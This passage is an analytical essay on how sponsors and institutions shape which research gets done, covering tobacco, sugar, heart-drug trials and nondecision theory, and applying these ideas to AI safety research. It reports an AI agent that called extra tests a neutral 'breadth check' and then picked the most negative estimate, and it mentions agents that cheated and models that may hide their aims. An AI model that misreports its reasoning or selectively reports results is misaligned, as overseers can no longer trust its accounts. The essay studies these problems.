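A log can list every experiment without showing why the agent chose to report a particular one. The GPT models that Gunsilius and colleagues studied give users only a summary of their reasoning, and the researchers expect that the models mostly weigh results in the part users can't see. The reasons an agent does write down may also be unreliable. In the immigration analysis, GPT-6-Luna described its tests of further outcomes as a "breadth check" that would not affect its choice, but then chose the outcome with "the clearest negative estimate".

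One agent's log also doesn't show what other agents did. Suppose a manager starts ten agents on the same question and publishes only the best-looking report, with its full log. An auditor could confirm every line without learning about the other nine agents. The correction by Gunsilius and colleagues has the same limit, since it assumes that nobody changed the instructions after seeing some results. To close this gap, whoever runs the computers would have to record every run, including those that people abandoned.

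Even that record, like a registry of trials, could not include experiments that nobody thought to run.

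## How have sponsors steered research with sound studies?

Some experiments are never run because funders prefer other questions. A sponsor with a product to protect can steer a whole field this way, even if the scientists it pays work carefully and report everything they find. The best-documented examples come from the tobacco, sugar and drug industries. Companies in all three also acted dishonestly, so it takes some care to work out what the sound studies contributed.

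### Tobacco

On 14 December 1953, the heads of the largest American tobacco companies met the public relations firm Hill & Knowlton at the Plaza Hotel in New York to plan a response to research linking cigarettes to lung cancer. John Hill, who ran the firm, convinced them that supporting science was better than shunning it, according to *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature* (2024). The companies set up the Tobacco Industry Research Committee, which later became the Council for Tobacco Research. Hill & Knowlton ran the committee from the floor below its own offices in the Empire State Building, according to TobaccoTactics' *Tobacco Industry Research Committee*.

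The council chose projects much as a public funder does. Harmon McAllister, who became its scientific director in 1991, explained the procedure in testimony for the tobacco companies (*Joint Defendants' Direct Examination of Harmon McAllister, Ph.D*). A board of scientists rated each application, and the director used the board's advice to decide which to fund.

But the tobacco companies had picked the original board, and they chose nobody known to believe that cigarettes cause disease. Clarence Cook Little, its first chairman, testified in 1960 that the committee had not studied tobacco smoke because nobody had proved that smoke causes cancer. In a 1989 survey of scientists with grants from the council, only one in six said their research had anything to do with how smoking affects health, though the others may have done excellent biology.

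The industry also took an interest in other causes of disease. SourceWatch, a wiki about corporate influence, describes a proposed publicity campaign with two themes. One was that smokers differ from non-smokers in heredity, lifestyle and stress. The other was that air pollution, viruses, food additives and hazards at work contribute to the diseases people blame on smoking. Some of this is true, since air pollution and asbestos do cause lung cancer. As O'Connor and Freeborn's calculation showed, good evidence for one real cause can make people less suspicious of another.

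Five tobacco companies later funded the Center for Indoor Air Research. Lisa Bero, who studies how sponsors affect research, described its projects at a workshop reported in the National Academies' *Sponsor Influences on the Quality and Independence of Health Research* (2023). Most were peer reviewed and examined questions such as whether carpet fumes are harmful or whether an office plant improves the air. None of the peer-reviewed projects focused on secondhand smoke. The secondhand smoke projects skipped peer review and were used in court cases instead of being published in scientific journals.

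The centre also paid for work on asthma in poor city neighbourhoods. According to *Tobacco Industry Efforts to Respond to Smoke-Free Policies in Multi-Unit Housing*, Philip Morris had already drawn on scientific studies to blame children's breathing problems on damp homes, infections, heredity and gas cooking. All of these can affect a child's breathing, but the company also claimed, mistakenly or dishonestly, that tobacco smoke does not.

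Other conduct was plainly deceptive. A chemist at the tobacco company R.J. Reynolds concluded in 1953 that clinical studies tended to confirm the link between smoking and lung cancer, yet the industry denied for more than four decades that anyone had proved it. *Seeking to be seen as legitimate members of the scientific community* (2023) describes how the companies also hid what they knew about how addictive nicotine is. A 1998 legal settlement dissolved the council and the indoor-air centre, and in 2006 a court banned the companies from rebuilding them. The industry hid evidence and paid for distractions at the same time, so it is hard to say how much each delayed action on smoking.

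### Sugar and tooth decay

The sugar industry's influence on dental research is a clearer example. In 1966, the US National Institute of Dental Research began planning a programme to eradicate tooth decay within ten years. In *Sugar Industry Influence on the Scientific Agenda*, Kearns, Glantz and Schmidt (2015) reconstructed what happened next, using 319 industry documents from the papers of a chemist who had advised the industry's research foundation.

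The foundation knew by 1950 that sugar damages teeth. In its annual report for that year, it described the aim of its dental research as finding ways to control decay other than eating less carbohydrate. Between 1967 and 1970, it helped fund a British laboratory working on a vaccine against decay and an enzyme to break up plaque. Both ideas were reasonable, if not very promising. Government scientists had already tried them, and the enzyme had shown some promise in rodents, but the vaccine had failed in hamsters.

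Meanwhile, the institute's advisory council had listed changes to diet as one of three main areas for research. Robert Stephan, a scientist at the institute, was developing an animal test to measure how much decay different foods cause, and it was likely to show that sugary foods cause a lot.

In October 1969, the industry convened its own panel on tooth decay. The participants included eight of the nine members of the government committee that was setting the programme's priorities. The industry then sent the institute a report on what to study. Kearns and colleagues compared this report line by line with the institute's 1971 call for research proposals and found that 78% of the report appeared in the call, word for word or paraphrased. The call covered fluoride, the bacteria that cause decay, and additives that might make sugary food less harmful. It left out ways to limit how much sugar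 people eat.

None of this required a false result. Fluoride does protect teeth, and a scientist who answered the call could do honest and useful work. But the programme failed to reduce tooth decay significantly, and Kearns and colleagues call it a missed opportunity.

Their evidence comes from one set of industry papers, and they could not interview the people involved. The institute was interested in some of the same methods before the industry's report arrived, so the 78% overstates how much the industry changed. That earlier interest does less to explain why diet research was dropped, because the institute's own advisers had asked for it. Officials might have dropped it anyway, perhaps because they doubted people would give up sweets.

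### Sugar and heart disease

A better-known claim about the sugar industry has weaker support. In 1967, three Harvard nutritionists published a review in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that treated fat, not sugar, as the main dietary cause of heart disease. The sugar industry had paid for the review, which didn't disclose the funding. In a 2016 paper, Cristin Kearns, Laura Schmidt and Stanton Glantz argued that the reviewers had judged the evidence against sugar more harshly than the evidence against fat.

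The historians David Merritt Johns and Gerald Oppenheimer replied in 2018 that there had been no conspiracy. In their account, which appears in CUNY SPH's *Researchers challenge claims that sugar industry shifted blame to fat* (2018), the Harvard group had just finished a study paid for by the dairy industry. It found that saturated fat raised cholesterol and that sugar had little effect. The result dismayed the dairy industry, but the sugar industry heard about it and offered the group money to review the literature. Most experts already blamed fat, and journals did not yet require authors to disclose their funders.

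The two sides then exchanged letters in the journal *Science*. In *The sugar industry's influence on policy*, Kearns, Schmidt and Apollonio (2018) wrote that the Harvard group's earlier beliefs have no bearing on whether its review was biased. They also denied having concluded that the review changed the course of dietary policy. Johns and Oppenheimer quoted interviews in which members of Kearns's team had said that the review delayed a scientific consensus for decades. They added that reviews in the 1960s usually mixed evidence with the author's opinions, and that nobody had shown this one would have been different without the money.

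Johns and Oppenheimer seem to be right on that last point. A review can be one-sided because the reviewers sincerely believe one side, and this group had already published a result that hurt its sponsor. But *The sugar industry's efforts to manipulate research on fluoride effectiveness and toxicity*, a highly critical 2025 history, dates the industry's funding of Fredrick Stare, one of the three reviewers, to 1944. The early date makes it harder to be sure that Stare's views came before the money, but it isn't evidence that the money changed them.

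The industry later behaved worse. In the 1970s, according to Kearns and colleagues, it stopped funding a project whose early data strengthened the case against sugar and did not disclose the data, which is another example of the file drawer problem. The 1967 review is more relevant here because the sponsor may have got what it wanted simply by choosing scientists who already agreed with it.

### Coca-Cola and exercise

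Bero told the National Academies workshop that Coca-Cola has been much more likely to fund research on exercise than on sugar. Other food companies show a similar preference. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* describes a study in which 40% of industry-sponsored projects concerned lack of physical activity and 10% concerned highly processed food.

A health official who reads every study the companies have paid for will learn a lot about how exercise affects weight and much less about how soft drinks do. The official would not learn more about soft drinks by checking the exercise trials more carefully.

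### How drug companies choose what to compare

Several choices in a drug trial affect what doctors can learn, starting with which treatment to study. Alice Fabbri of the University of Sydney told Lyons (2018) that medical companies tend to fund research on products that could earn a lot of money, such as drugs and devices. A treatment that nobody can patent has no such sponsor.

A company must also choose what to compare its drug with. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* cites a 2006 overview in which most industry-funded trials compared the company's drug with a placebo, another of the company's drugs or a different dose of the same drug. If three companies each show that their drug beats a placebo, all three results may be true, but a doctor still doesn't know which drug to prescribe. Each company could pay for a trial against its rivals' drugs, but it would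 risk showing that a rival's drug is better.

Sponsored trials come out better for the sponsor. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), a review by the medical evidence organisation Cochrane, combined 75 papers comparing sponsored studies of drugs and devices with other studies. Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to find that the product worked. If half of the other studies found that the product worked, about 64% of the sponsored ones would. Sponsored studies were also 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion.

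The standard checks for bias did not account for this. They cover, for example, whether researchers assigned patients to treatments at random and followed them to the end of the trial. Sponsored studies did as well as the others on most of these checks and better on blinding, which means keeping patients and doctors from knowing who gets which treatment.

Cochrane attributes the favourable results to bias that its usual tools don't detect. A convenient comparison could produce that bias, but the ratio alone can't separate this from other causes. Companies may also be good at picking drugs that work, and some unfavourable trials go unpublished. Bero found that seven of 19 company-sponsored trials of gabapentin for nerve pain were never published. The conclusions of sponsored studies also matched their results less often, a sign of spin.

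### Industrial selection

The choice of what to measure can matter even more, and companies don't have to make that choice themselves. *Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (Holman and Bruner, 2017) describes how sponsors can change a field's methods without changing any scientist's mind. Its example is a group of heart drugs that may have killed tens of thousands of people or more.

In the 1970s, many doctors believed that irregular heartbeats set off most heart attacks, and that a drug that suppressed them should therefore prevent the attacks. Bernard Lown, the Harvard professor who proposed this, warned that the drugs could make the heartbeat worse and thought most patients did not need them. His group therefore treated only high-risk patients and tested whether the drugs kept people alive. Two other researchers, Joel Morganroth and Robert Winkle, were more enthusiastic and measured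 whether the drugs suppressed irregular beats. That took days or weeks, while measuring survival took years and cost far more.

Drug companies funded Morganroth and Winkle, organised a conference on how the US drug regulator should evaluate the drugs, and arranged for Morganroth to chair it. One speaker argued that measuring deaths would be unreasonably expensive. Scientists who disagreed were in the audience, but none gave a talk on how to measure whether the drugs worked.

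When Winkle found signs of deadly side effects and began more rigorous tests, the companies cancelled their contracts. Researchers whose methods still suited the companies kept their funding and published a lot. This made them influential, so they wrote textbooks and sat on the regulator's advisory panels. By the mid-1980s, even researchers without industry money were judging drugs by how well they suppressed irregular heartbeats.

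Then a large randomised trial tested whether the drugs saved lives. Its first results, published in 1989, showed that the drugs made patients much more likely to die. Several industry-funded researchers had leading roles in the trial, which is a good reason to think they were honest. Morganroth recommended much the same methods before and after he took industry money.

The earlier studies could also have passed any ordinary check. The drugs did suppress irregular beats, and anyone who repeated the measurements would have confirmed it. Doctors needed to know whether patients lived longer, and the companies had paid for very little research on that.

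Holman and Bruner tested the idea in a simulation, partly to answer the suspicion that the money must have influenced the scientists unconsciously. The simulated scientists compare a drug with no treatment, and 45% of patients recover with the drug and 50% without it. Each scientist measures success slightly differently, so some methods make the drug look better than it is. They all share their results and update their beliefs by Bayes' rule. Occasionally a scientist leaves, and a newcomer learns the method of someone already in the field. Scientists who run more trials are more likely to teach the newcomer.

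The company looks for scientists whose methods make the drug look good, for example those who would see it succeed more than 48% of the time, and pays for them to run extra trials. It does not change their methods, data or beliefs.

To see the effect on training, suppose 20 scientists each run 75 trials a round, and the company pays everyone with a favourable method to run another 100.

| Scientists with a favourable method | Chance that a newcomer learns one, without funding | Chance with funding |
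|---|---|---|
| 4 of 20 | 20% | 37% |
| 8 of 20 | 40% | 61% |
| 12 of 20 | 60% | 78% |

With four such scientists, 20% of those who leave have a favourable method, but 37% of those who arrive learn one, so the group tends to grow. Each new member also gets funding, and the group's extra trials make up a larger share of the evidence everyone else sees. In the simulations, even modest funding made the community noticeably less likely to settle on the better option, and larger amounts reduced that likelihood further.

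A sponsor can steer research with sound studies only if scientists already use different methods, the field rewards productive people, and the sponsor can choose whom to support. If every scientist measured success the same way, the sponsor would have no methods to choose between.

Money from an independent funder can add to a company's influence on research. If a public agency supports anyone who runs more than 75 trials a round, a scientist who can run 60 alone and 20 more with the company's money will qualify, while a scientist who runs 70 without help will not. When the simulated agency ignored trials the company had paid for, its money made the community much more reliable. Many of the industry-funded heart researchers also got government grants.

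The simulation shows that selection could mislead a community of honest scientists, but it doesn't show that selection alone explains what happened with the heart drugs. Different methods caused some errors even without a sponsor. The simulated scientists also accept one another's results without asking whether a colleague is measuring the right thing. Real scientists do ask, and they eventually ran the trial that settled the question about the heart drugs, about a decade after Lown's warning. Doctors were prescribing the drugs widely in the meantime.

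### How common is steering?

A 2018 review by Fabbri and colleagues, the largest survey of the evidence, found 36 studies of how industry sponsorship affects research agendas. Nineteen compared research topics across sponsors and showed that industry tends to favour products and activities it can sell. Seven used internal company documents to show how industries had reshaped entire fields to support their legal and political positions. The remaining ten asked researchers about their experience, and those with industry funding tended to shift towards applied work with commercial uses (University of Sydney, 2018). Researchers disagreed about whether this was a problem, and their opinions tended to depend on whether they accepted industry money.

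*The Science for Profit Model* (Legg, Hatchard and Gilmore, 2021) draws on 68 publications about eight industries, including alcohol, gambling and fossil fuels. It lists paying for "safe" research separately from suppressing results or controlling how scientists analyse their data, though companies often combine these strategies. Legg and colleagues looked for publications about industry strategies, so their list shows what companies have done but not how often.

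Two other findings suggest that industry is only part of the explanation for missing research. *Whose shoulders is health research standing on* (2021) notes that studies disagree about whether commercial ties have skewed universities' agendas. It also criticises both sides for relying on interviews and case studies, since researchers may not notice what has influenced them. *Study sponsorship and the nutrition research agenda* (Fabbri, Chartres and colleagues, 2017) examined 213 trials of diets for obesity. Two thirds of the trials funded by the food industry tested changes to particular nutrients. But only about 1% of all the trials tested a whole pattern of eating, and hardly any, whoever funded them, considered how processed the food was.

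Industry also pays for research that people need. Drug companies ran the antidepressant trials that let the US regulator judge whether the drugs worked, and companies carry out most safety tests on industrial chemicals. The dairy industry paid for good evidence against butter. Without these sponsors, public funders might have paid for some of this work, but probably not all of it. Dismissing a study because of who paid for it would be a mistake, and readers have better reason to ask what else the sponsor could have studied.

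### AI companies that study their own models

AI companies pay for a good deal of research on the safety of their own products, and often do it themselves. For example, Anthropic ran the August 2026 study in which agents retrained an early version of its Opus 4.8.

The preference for what can be sold probably carries over to alignment research. Customers want a model that doesn't invent facts or obey instructions hidden in a web page, so research on those faults improves the product. Research on whether the company should delay its next model has less commercial appeal. Companies therefore have a reason to favour some topics, but a list of topics can't show that they acted on it. The existence of good benchmarks gave Anthropic's researchers another reason to choose their ten faults.

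The conditions for industrial selection also seem to hold in alignment research. Researchers disagree about which methods are good, productive people gain influence, and companies decide whom to hire and who gets computing time. A benchmark that gives a score within an hour appeals for the same reason as counting irregular heartbeats. Even if it measures safety badly, the researchers who use it could come to dominate the field because they produce so many results.

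AI agents could speed this up. In Holman and Bruner's largest funding scheme, the company's money a little more than doubled an average scientist's output. If agents multiplied one scientist's output by ten, that person would train about a third of the newcomers in a field of 20 scientists. Agents that learn from published papers might pick up the dominant methods in a similar way. Nobody has shown that this is happening in alignment research, and the simulation was not about AI.

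The comparison with tobacco is weaker on motive. Cigarette companies could not make their product safe, and they profited as long as people were unsure whether it was harmful. An AI company loses customers if its models misbehave badly, so it has some reason to find and fix faults. It is more like a drug company, which wants its drug to work but would rather not learn that a rival's is better. AI companies also publish some unflattering results, such as Anthropic's account of how its agents cheated, whereas the tobacco companies publicly denied what some of their own scientists believed.

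In other ways, an AI company has more control than these sponsors did. It can tell its own staff what to work on, so it doesn't need to find outside scientists with convenient methods. Outsiders may also be unable to fill the gaps. Scientists could compare smokers with non-smokers without asking a tobacco company, but nobody can test an unreleased model unless its developer allows it. Anthropic could veto even METR's review of its risk report, whereas a drug company can't veto the US regulator's verdict on a trial.

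Outsiders would also have difficulty finding out whether a company had steered its research. Historians know why the sugar industry paid for a tooth-decay vaccine because an adviser's papers ended up in a university archive. A reader of an AI company's published studies can see who paid for them, but not which proposals the company turned down.

Independent funding could help, but a funder that gives grants to the researchers with the most results may mostly support people whose output depends on a company's models and computers.

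## Why are some questions never studied, though no one forbids them?

A question can go unstudied even when no sponsor steers researchers away from it. Sociologists use the term "undone science" for research that campaigners or other citizens' groups say would benefit many people, but that scientists have left unfunded, unfinished or ignored. *Undone Science* (Frickel, Gibbon and colleagues, 2010) collects four examples.

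They build on an explanation that David Hess, one of the group, gave in 2007. As research gets more complicated and expensive, scientists depend on whoever can pay for it. Business and political elites set the priorities of both private and public funders, and research tends to reflect their interests and assumptions. A group that wants to challenge a company or a government may then find that nobody has produced the evidence it needs. This is only a tendency, because funders differ, elites disagree and some projects cost little. But scientists who produce such evidence may lose standing among their colleagues.

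Undone science is a gap in research that someone knows about and wants to fill, so *Undone science and social movements* (2015) classes it as a "known unknown". If nobody yet suspects that a material causes cancer, the missing study doesn't count, because nobody can complain that it is missing. Other people may know about the same gap and think that filling it would be dangerous or a waste of time. A complaint from campaigners therefore shows that somebody has thought of a question, but not that the answer would be worth having.

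### One chemical at a time

Factories around the Great Lakes had polluted the environment with long-lasting chemicals that contain chlorine. Jeff Howard, another member of the group, studied the dispute that followed by interviewing 27 regulators, campaigners, advisers and chemists, and by reading reports, press coverage and testimony to the US Congress.

In the early 1990s, Greenpeace and the International Joint Commission, which advises the US and Canadian governments, proposed that industry give up most uses of chlorine. Some chlorinated chemicals, such as the insecticide DDT, had been found harmful only after years of use. The campaigners wanted governments to presume that the whole class was dangerous. Regulators judged each chemical separately, and an industry group, the Chlorine Chemistry Council, insisted that this was the only scientific approach.

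| | Judging each chemical | Judging the whole class |
|---|---|---|
| Who has to prove the case | The public has to show that a chemical is harmful | Companies have to show that a chemical is essential and safe |
| Research this encourages | Tests of suspect chemicals, and new chlorine products | Replacements for chlorine |
| Research this leaves undone | A systematic search for every harmful chemical, and replacements for chlorine | Tests of chemicals that no company wants to defend |

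Even if every test of a single chlorinated chemical were sound, regulators would still not learn how dangerous the whole class was. There are tens of thousands of chlorinated substances, perhaps hundreds of thousands, counting by-products and breakdown products. If there were 50,000 and regulators could test 100 a year, testing them all would take 500 years. Testing every pair for combined effects would require about 1.25 billion tests. The commission added that factories produce these compounds in mixtures that nobody can precisely predict or control.

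Howard calls such a search undoable science, because regulators have neither the money nor the technical means to finish it. Calling for more research can therefore do harm, since anyone who asks for more tests of individual chemicals is also supporting a system that can never test them all.

The industry's position had some merit, because chlorinated chemicals differ and a rule for all of them would restrict some that do no harm. But research could have helped to settle how many. If regulators had tested 300 of the chemicals chosen at random, they could have estimated the harmful share of the class to within about six percentage points. They can't get that estimate by testing only chemicals that already look suspicious, no matter how many they test.

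No one systematically developed replacements either. Companies had spent a century improving chlorine products, which left few chemists and little money for alternatives. One of Howard's sources, who opposed the commission's proposal, agreed that society could live without chlorine but thought it never would, "because that is not our history".

Greenpeace and the commission dropped the proposal in the mid-1990s. An international treaty signed in 2001 phased out twelve chlorinated pollutants, but its negotiators chose each one individually, based on its record. Thousands of others, which scientists have studied far less, are still in use. *Biden's other green promise*, from E&E News, describes a similar practice in northern Indiana, where regulators typically issue a permit for each factory without adding up the pollution residents breathe from all of them.

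### Air, cancer and studies that scientists avoid

Official measurements can also determine which questions researchers are able to answer. Gwen Ottinger volunteered for two environmental groups in California and Louisiana between 2001 and 2003, and interviewed more than 50 activists, residents, regulators and company representatives. The groups helped people living near refineries collect air samples in cheap devices called buckets. A bucket takes in air for a few minutes, so residents can use it during an accident. Regulators usually collect air for 24 hours every sixth day, and Louisiana's legal limits apply to averages over eight hours or a year.

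In 2001, activists reported that a bucket sample taken near a Louisiana refinery contained 29 times the legal limit of benzene, which causes cancer. A state official told Ottinger, correctly, that nobody can compare such samples with the limit. If benzene reached 29 times the limit for ten minutes a day and the air was otherwise clean, the daily average would be only a fifth of the limit. But residents wanted to know whether the peaks were making them ill, which the official measurements could not show. When Shell began its own monitoring in one Louisiana town, it measured long-term averages too.

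The official standards also helped the residents. Laboratories analysed the bucket samples with the same federal method regulators used, so experts found it harder to dismiss the results as errors.

Many of the people who might have asked for different breast cancer studies did not want them. Sahra Gibbon spent several years observing a British breast cancer charity, interviewed more than 45 of its fundraisers, advocates, scientists and staff, and held five focus groups. Most of the women who supported the charity raised money for genetic research and thought that scientists should choose the topics. A smaller group of activists wanted more research on pollution and other environmental causes but had little influence. Gibbon thinks environmental causes might still get more attention, because geneticists have become interested in how genes and the environment interact.

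Campaigners can also stop research. Joanna Kempner's team interviewed 41 researchers at prestigious American universities about work they avoided because it was too contentious. Formal rules explained some of these decisions, but more often the researchers had seen what happened to a colleague and decided to avoid similar work. One worked with mice and flies instead of primates for fear of animal rights activists. Others avoided testing whether alcoholics can learn to drink in moderation, because groups that favour lifelong abstinence would object.

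This makes Hess's emphasis on elites seem too narrow, since animal rights activists had little money or official power. The four studies can't show how common undone science is, because three concern health and the environment, and Kempner's team chose its fields to find a range of experiences, not to measure how often they occur.

### Power over what people discuss

Political scientists had argued about a similar problem since the early 1960s. Robert Dahl wanted to find out whether a small elite ran New Haven, Connecticut. As Steven Lukes explains in a 1974 essay reprinted in *Power* (Lukes, 2021), Dahl examined decisions about urban redevelopment, schools and party nominations. For each one, he recorded who proposed the winning option, who blocked someone else's proposal and whose proposal failed. He counted the people with the largest share of the successes as the most influential.

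Different people were influential in different areas. Dahl concluded that no single elite ran the city, and that almost any dissatisfied group could find a politician to speak for it. Scholars who held this view became known as pluralists.

Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz replied in 1962 that power has two faces and Dahl had looked at only one. A group has power when it wins an argument, but also when it can keep the argument from starting. If nobody in New Haven dared to propose a tax that the largest companies would hate, the tax would not have appeared in Dahl's table.

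*Decisions and Nondecisions* (Bachrach and Baratz, 1963) uses the term nondecision-making for what happens when a community's dominant values, its rules and the existing balance of power keep a grievance from becoming an issue that anyone has to decide. This is different from deciding to do nothing. A council that debates a tax and rejects it has made a decision, but if the tax never comes up, there is no vote to record.

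A demand can fail at several points. People may never voice it, or voice it only in private. Officials may use procedure to keep it off the agenda, or set up a committee that reduces the pressure to act. In Bachrach and Baratz's later study of Baltimore, the mayor and business leaders used appointments and task forces to keep the demands of black residents from becoming a political threat. Even after a demand succeeds, the people who carry it out can weaken it.

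Their 1963 example comes from a small town that two sociologists called Springdale. The school administrators had serious complaints, but they knew that rural values prevailed in the town, that most of its leaders were not professionals and that it traditionally settled every issue by unanimous vote. They expected a bad reaction, so they kept quiet, though nobody had threatened them or rejected their complaints.

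### Two steel towns

Matthew Crenson tested the idea in *The Un-Politics of Air Pollution*, a 1971 book that Lukes discusses at length. Crenson asked why some American cities took so long to act on dirty air. Differences in how polluted the cities were or who lived in them could not fully explain the delay.

Gary and East Chicago are neighbouring steel towns in Indiana. They were equally polluted and had similar populations, but East Chicago passed a clean air law in 1949 and Gary did not pass one until 1962. Gary had a strong party organisation and depended on one company, US Steel, which had built the town. East Chicago had several steel companies and no strong party organisation.

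For years nobody in Gary raised the issue of air pollution, because people expected US Steel to object. When activists did raise it, company executives agreed that the pollution was terrible and took no position on the proposed law. One activist told Crenson, "If only there had been a fight, then something might have been accomplished!" US Steel seldom intervened, yet even the law that Gary finally passed reflected the company's interests.

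Two towns can't show whether the company or the party mattered more, so Crenson analysed interviews with political leaders in 51 cities. Air pollution was less likely to become an issue where industry had a reputation for power or kept silent about pollution. Strong parties also tended to hold the issue back, except where industry seemed powerful, apparently because a party there could use the issue to gain influence with industry.

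Crenson also found that one issue could crowd out another. Where leaders were concerned with attracting business, they tended to ignore dirty air. The benefits of clean air are also spread over everyone, while a few companies bear the cost. The companies therefore have a strong reason to resist, and no single resident gains enough to make a fight worthwhile.

Residents of Gary may also have kept quiet because they feared for their jobs. Lukes thinks people would obviously rather not breathe poison, as long as cleaner air would not put them out of work. If it would have, some of the silence might have been a choice residents would have defended.

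### When nobody has a grievance

Bachrach and Baratz thought that if an investigator found no conflict or grievance, even a hidden one, no one could tell whether people had been silenced or simply agreed. Lukes considers this too cautious, because the most effective way to avoid a conflict is to shape what people want so that they never feel they have anything to complain about. He calls this the third dimension of power, and other writers call it the third face. People may accept their place because they can't imagine an alternative, or because they think it natural or even good for them.

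This is hard to prove, because contented people and successfully misled people may say the same things. Lukes suggests looking at what they do when the pressure eases or a way out appears. For example, many Untouchables, the people at the bottom of India's caste system, converted to Islam, Christianity or Buddhism, which offered a hope of escaping it. Their conversions are evidence that not everyone genuinely accepted the system, even if it looked that way. Lukes accepts that such evidence is never conclusive.

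An encyclopedia entry by Lukes (2012) mentions two rival explanations. James Scott argues that oppressed people usually know what is being done to them and only pretend to consent. Jon Elster points out that people often give up wanting what they think they can't have, whether or not anyone encourages them to.

The supporters of the British cancer charity may have absorbed its view of what research is for, or they may have reasonably concluded that geneticists know more than they do. Gibbon's interviews record what the women thought but can't show what they would have thought if another kind of charity had recruited them.

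### Can anyone observe something that did not happen?

Pluralists such as Nelson Polsby, whom Lukes quotes, objected that every event has infinitely many alternatives. An outsider who picks out a few as important, without asking what local people want, will probably find what they expected to find.

Wolfinger (1971), in *Nondecisions and the Study of Local Politics*, argued that nobody could usefully research nondecisions. He thought the necessary data were hard or impossible to collect, and that even with them researchers could not draw sensible conclusions about who has power. Suppose a theory predicts that poor residents will demand higher taxes on the rich, and they don't. Either somebody's power stopped them or the theory is wrong, and the lack of demands doesn't show which. People may also stay out of politics because one person's effort would make little difference.

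Wolfinger also complained that the concept kept growing. In their 1970 book, Bachrach and Baratz defined a nondecision as one that suppresses or thwarts a challenge to the decision-maker's values or interests. Wolfinger wrote that, by this definition, a decision-maker seems to make a nondecision every time it wins. In Baltimore, Bachrach and Baratz counted both conservative appointments to city boards and liberal majorities on city task forces as nondecisions. *Nondecisions and Power* (1975) adds that they failed to separate covert control from a general bias in how a community works.

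These are serious objections to how people sometimes use the idea. If every possible outcome counts as evidence of hidden power, no outcome can show whether it exists. Wolfinger's *Rejoinder to Frey's "Comment"* reports that even Frederick Frey, a sympathetic critic, agreed that Bachrach and Baratz's research procedures were unsatisfactory.

But some non-events do leave evidence. An investigator can look for grievances that people have but don't raise. Polsby partly agreed, allowing that an outcome matters if a significant number of people wanted it and didn't get it. An investigator can also compare places, as Crenson did with Gary and East Chicago. East Chicago gives some idea of what Gary might have done without a single dominant company, which is better than relying on a theory of what residents ought to have wanted.

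Another approach is to ask people why they kept quiet, as Kempner's team did when it asked scientists which studies they had avoided and why. Such answers need some care, because a researcher may blame activists for stopping a study that was never going to happen. Powerful people may also keep quiet. Wolfinger mentions a study of Seattle, where most of the leading businessmen favoured a law to limit union power but were afraid to support it publicly, and voters rejected it.

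Lukes sensibly requires anyone who blames power for an omission to give reasons to think that people would otherwise have acted differently, and to identify what stopped them. Crenson's account of Gary nearly meets both conditions. The claim that research on chlorine replacements would have flourished without the industry meets them less well, because Howard had no second chemical industry for comparison.

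The objection matters less to someone who only wants to know whether research covers the questions behind a decision. A safety assessment that lacks an important answer is incomplete whether power, habit or bad luck caused the omission. Finding the cause mainly helps prevent further omissions. But Polsby's point about infinite alternatives also applies here, because every field has left an unlimited number of questions unanswered, and most of them are not worth answering.

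### How research agendas leave questions out

Woodhouse, Hess and colleagues (2002), in *Science Studies and Activism*, applied the idea of nondecisions to science. They urged scholars to study projects nobody began and methods nobody considered, and suggested several causes. Scientists may have cultural blind spots, the people affected may have no say in science policy, and earlier investments may keep a field on its old path. Often no group has both the money to pay for a study and an interest in its result.

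The process can start with how funders invite proposals. Researchers read the list of topics a funder wants and seldom spend a month on a proposal about anything else, much as the administrators in Springdale didn't bother to complain. Suppose a funder approves 30% of the proposals it receives on each of ten topics. A study like Dahl's would find that the funder treats every topic equally, but it would miss an eleventh topic on which nobody applied because everyone expected a refusal. Documents may reveal that a funder deliberately shaped the list, as the sugar industry helped to do for tooth decay, but there may be no such documents if everyone just copies last year's list.

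Researchers also tend to study questions that they can answer with existing data. A researcher who uses official air pollution records can study long-term averages right away, but would have to collect new samples to study ten-minute peaks. Each new paper on averages then makes averages seem a more normal thing to study. In AI, outside researchers can test the models that a company releases. If the company keeps its training records private, these researchers will probably publish a lot about how finished models behave and much less about how faults first developed.

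Career pressures also steer researchers away from some questions, even without threats from activists. A doctoral student with three years of funding can't run a ten-year study, and someone who needs a permanent job will usually prefer a question that colleagues already recognise. A neglected topic also has few people who can train newcomers or review their work. Scholars who study science have the same problem. Woodhouse and colleagues cite a count in which three of 366 articles, published over ten years in two of their field's journals, dealt with farming in poorer countries.

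Finally, a field may not accept a question as legitimate. An official of the Chlorine Chemistry Council said that judging chlorinated chemicals as a class would turn "nonsense" into science. People who hold that view don't consider studies of the class to be research, so they don't need to suppress them.

AI safety testing could develop the same blind spot. Developers mostly test one model at a time, as regulators tested one chemical at a time. But some questions are about a whole class of models, including ones that don't exist yet, such as whether a training method tends to produce models that hide their aims. Each model could pass its own tests without anyone studying the training method they share. Researchers do study training methods, so nobody has ruled this question out. But a company that has to decide next month whether to release a model has an obvious reason to spend its time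 on that model.

Not every such gap is a nondecision. Researchers sometimes ignore a question because they have no way to answer it, or because they tried and made no progress. Woodhouse and colleagues concede that nobody can calculate the correct balance of research, so nobody can prove that the existing balance is wrong. Following Lukes, one would need two things to show that a gap is a nondecision: a comparison, for example between laboratories with similar skills and different funders, and some evidence of what kept researchers away.

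### Could an AI researcher pass over questions without wanting to?

None of these writers discusses AI, so applying their ideas to it is an inference. An AI that does research without a stake in the outcome could not make a nondecision as defined in 1970, because it would have no interests to protect. In the broader 1963 account, a community's established values and rules can keep an issue from coming up even if nobody chooses to suppress it. An AI trained on past research could easily carry such rules forward.

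Suppose addiction researchers have avoided controlled-drinking trials for decades because they feared the reaction. Most of their papers would count a patient as a success only if the patient stopped drinking. An AI agent that learned from those papers would probably propose the same measure for its next trial. The agent does not share the researchers' fear, but it would continue a practice that began with it, and no one could tell that from the proposal.

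Training for approval could have a stronger effect. If developers reward an agent when reviewers like its proposals, the agent may stop producing the kinds reviewers tend to dislike. An interviewer in Springdale could still find out what the administrators wanted to say, but the agent might have no unspoken proposal to find. That is closer to Lukes's third dimension of power, because training would have changed which proposals the agent comes up with.

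There are also reasons to expect AI agents to neglect fewer questions than people do. Undone science is research that someone has asked for but nobody has carried out, and the requests often appear in campaign leaflets or records of public hearings that few specialists read. An agent can read all of these, and it has no career to protect and no home where protesters could harass it. Whether agents neglect fewer questions overall probably depends on how developers train them and what they ask them to look for.

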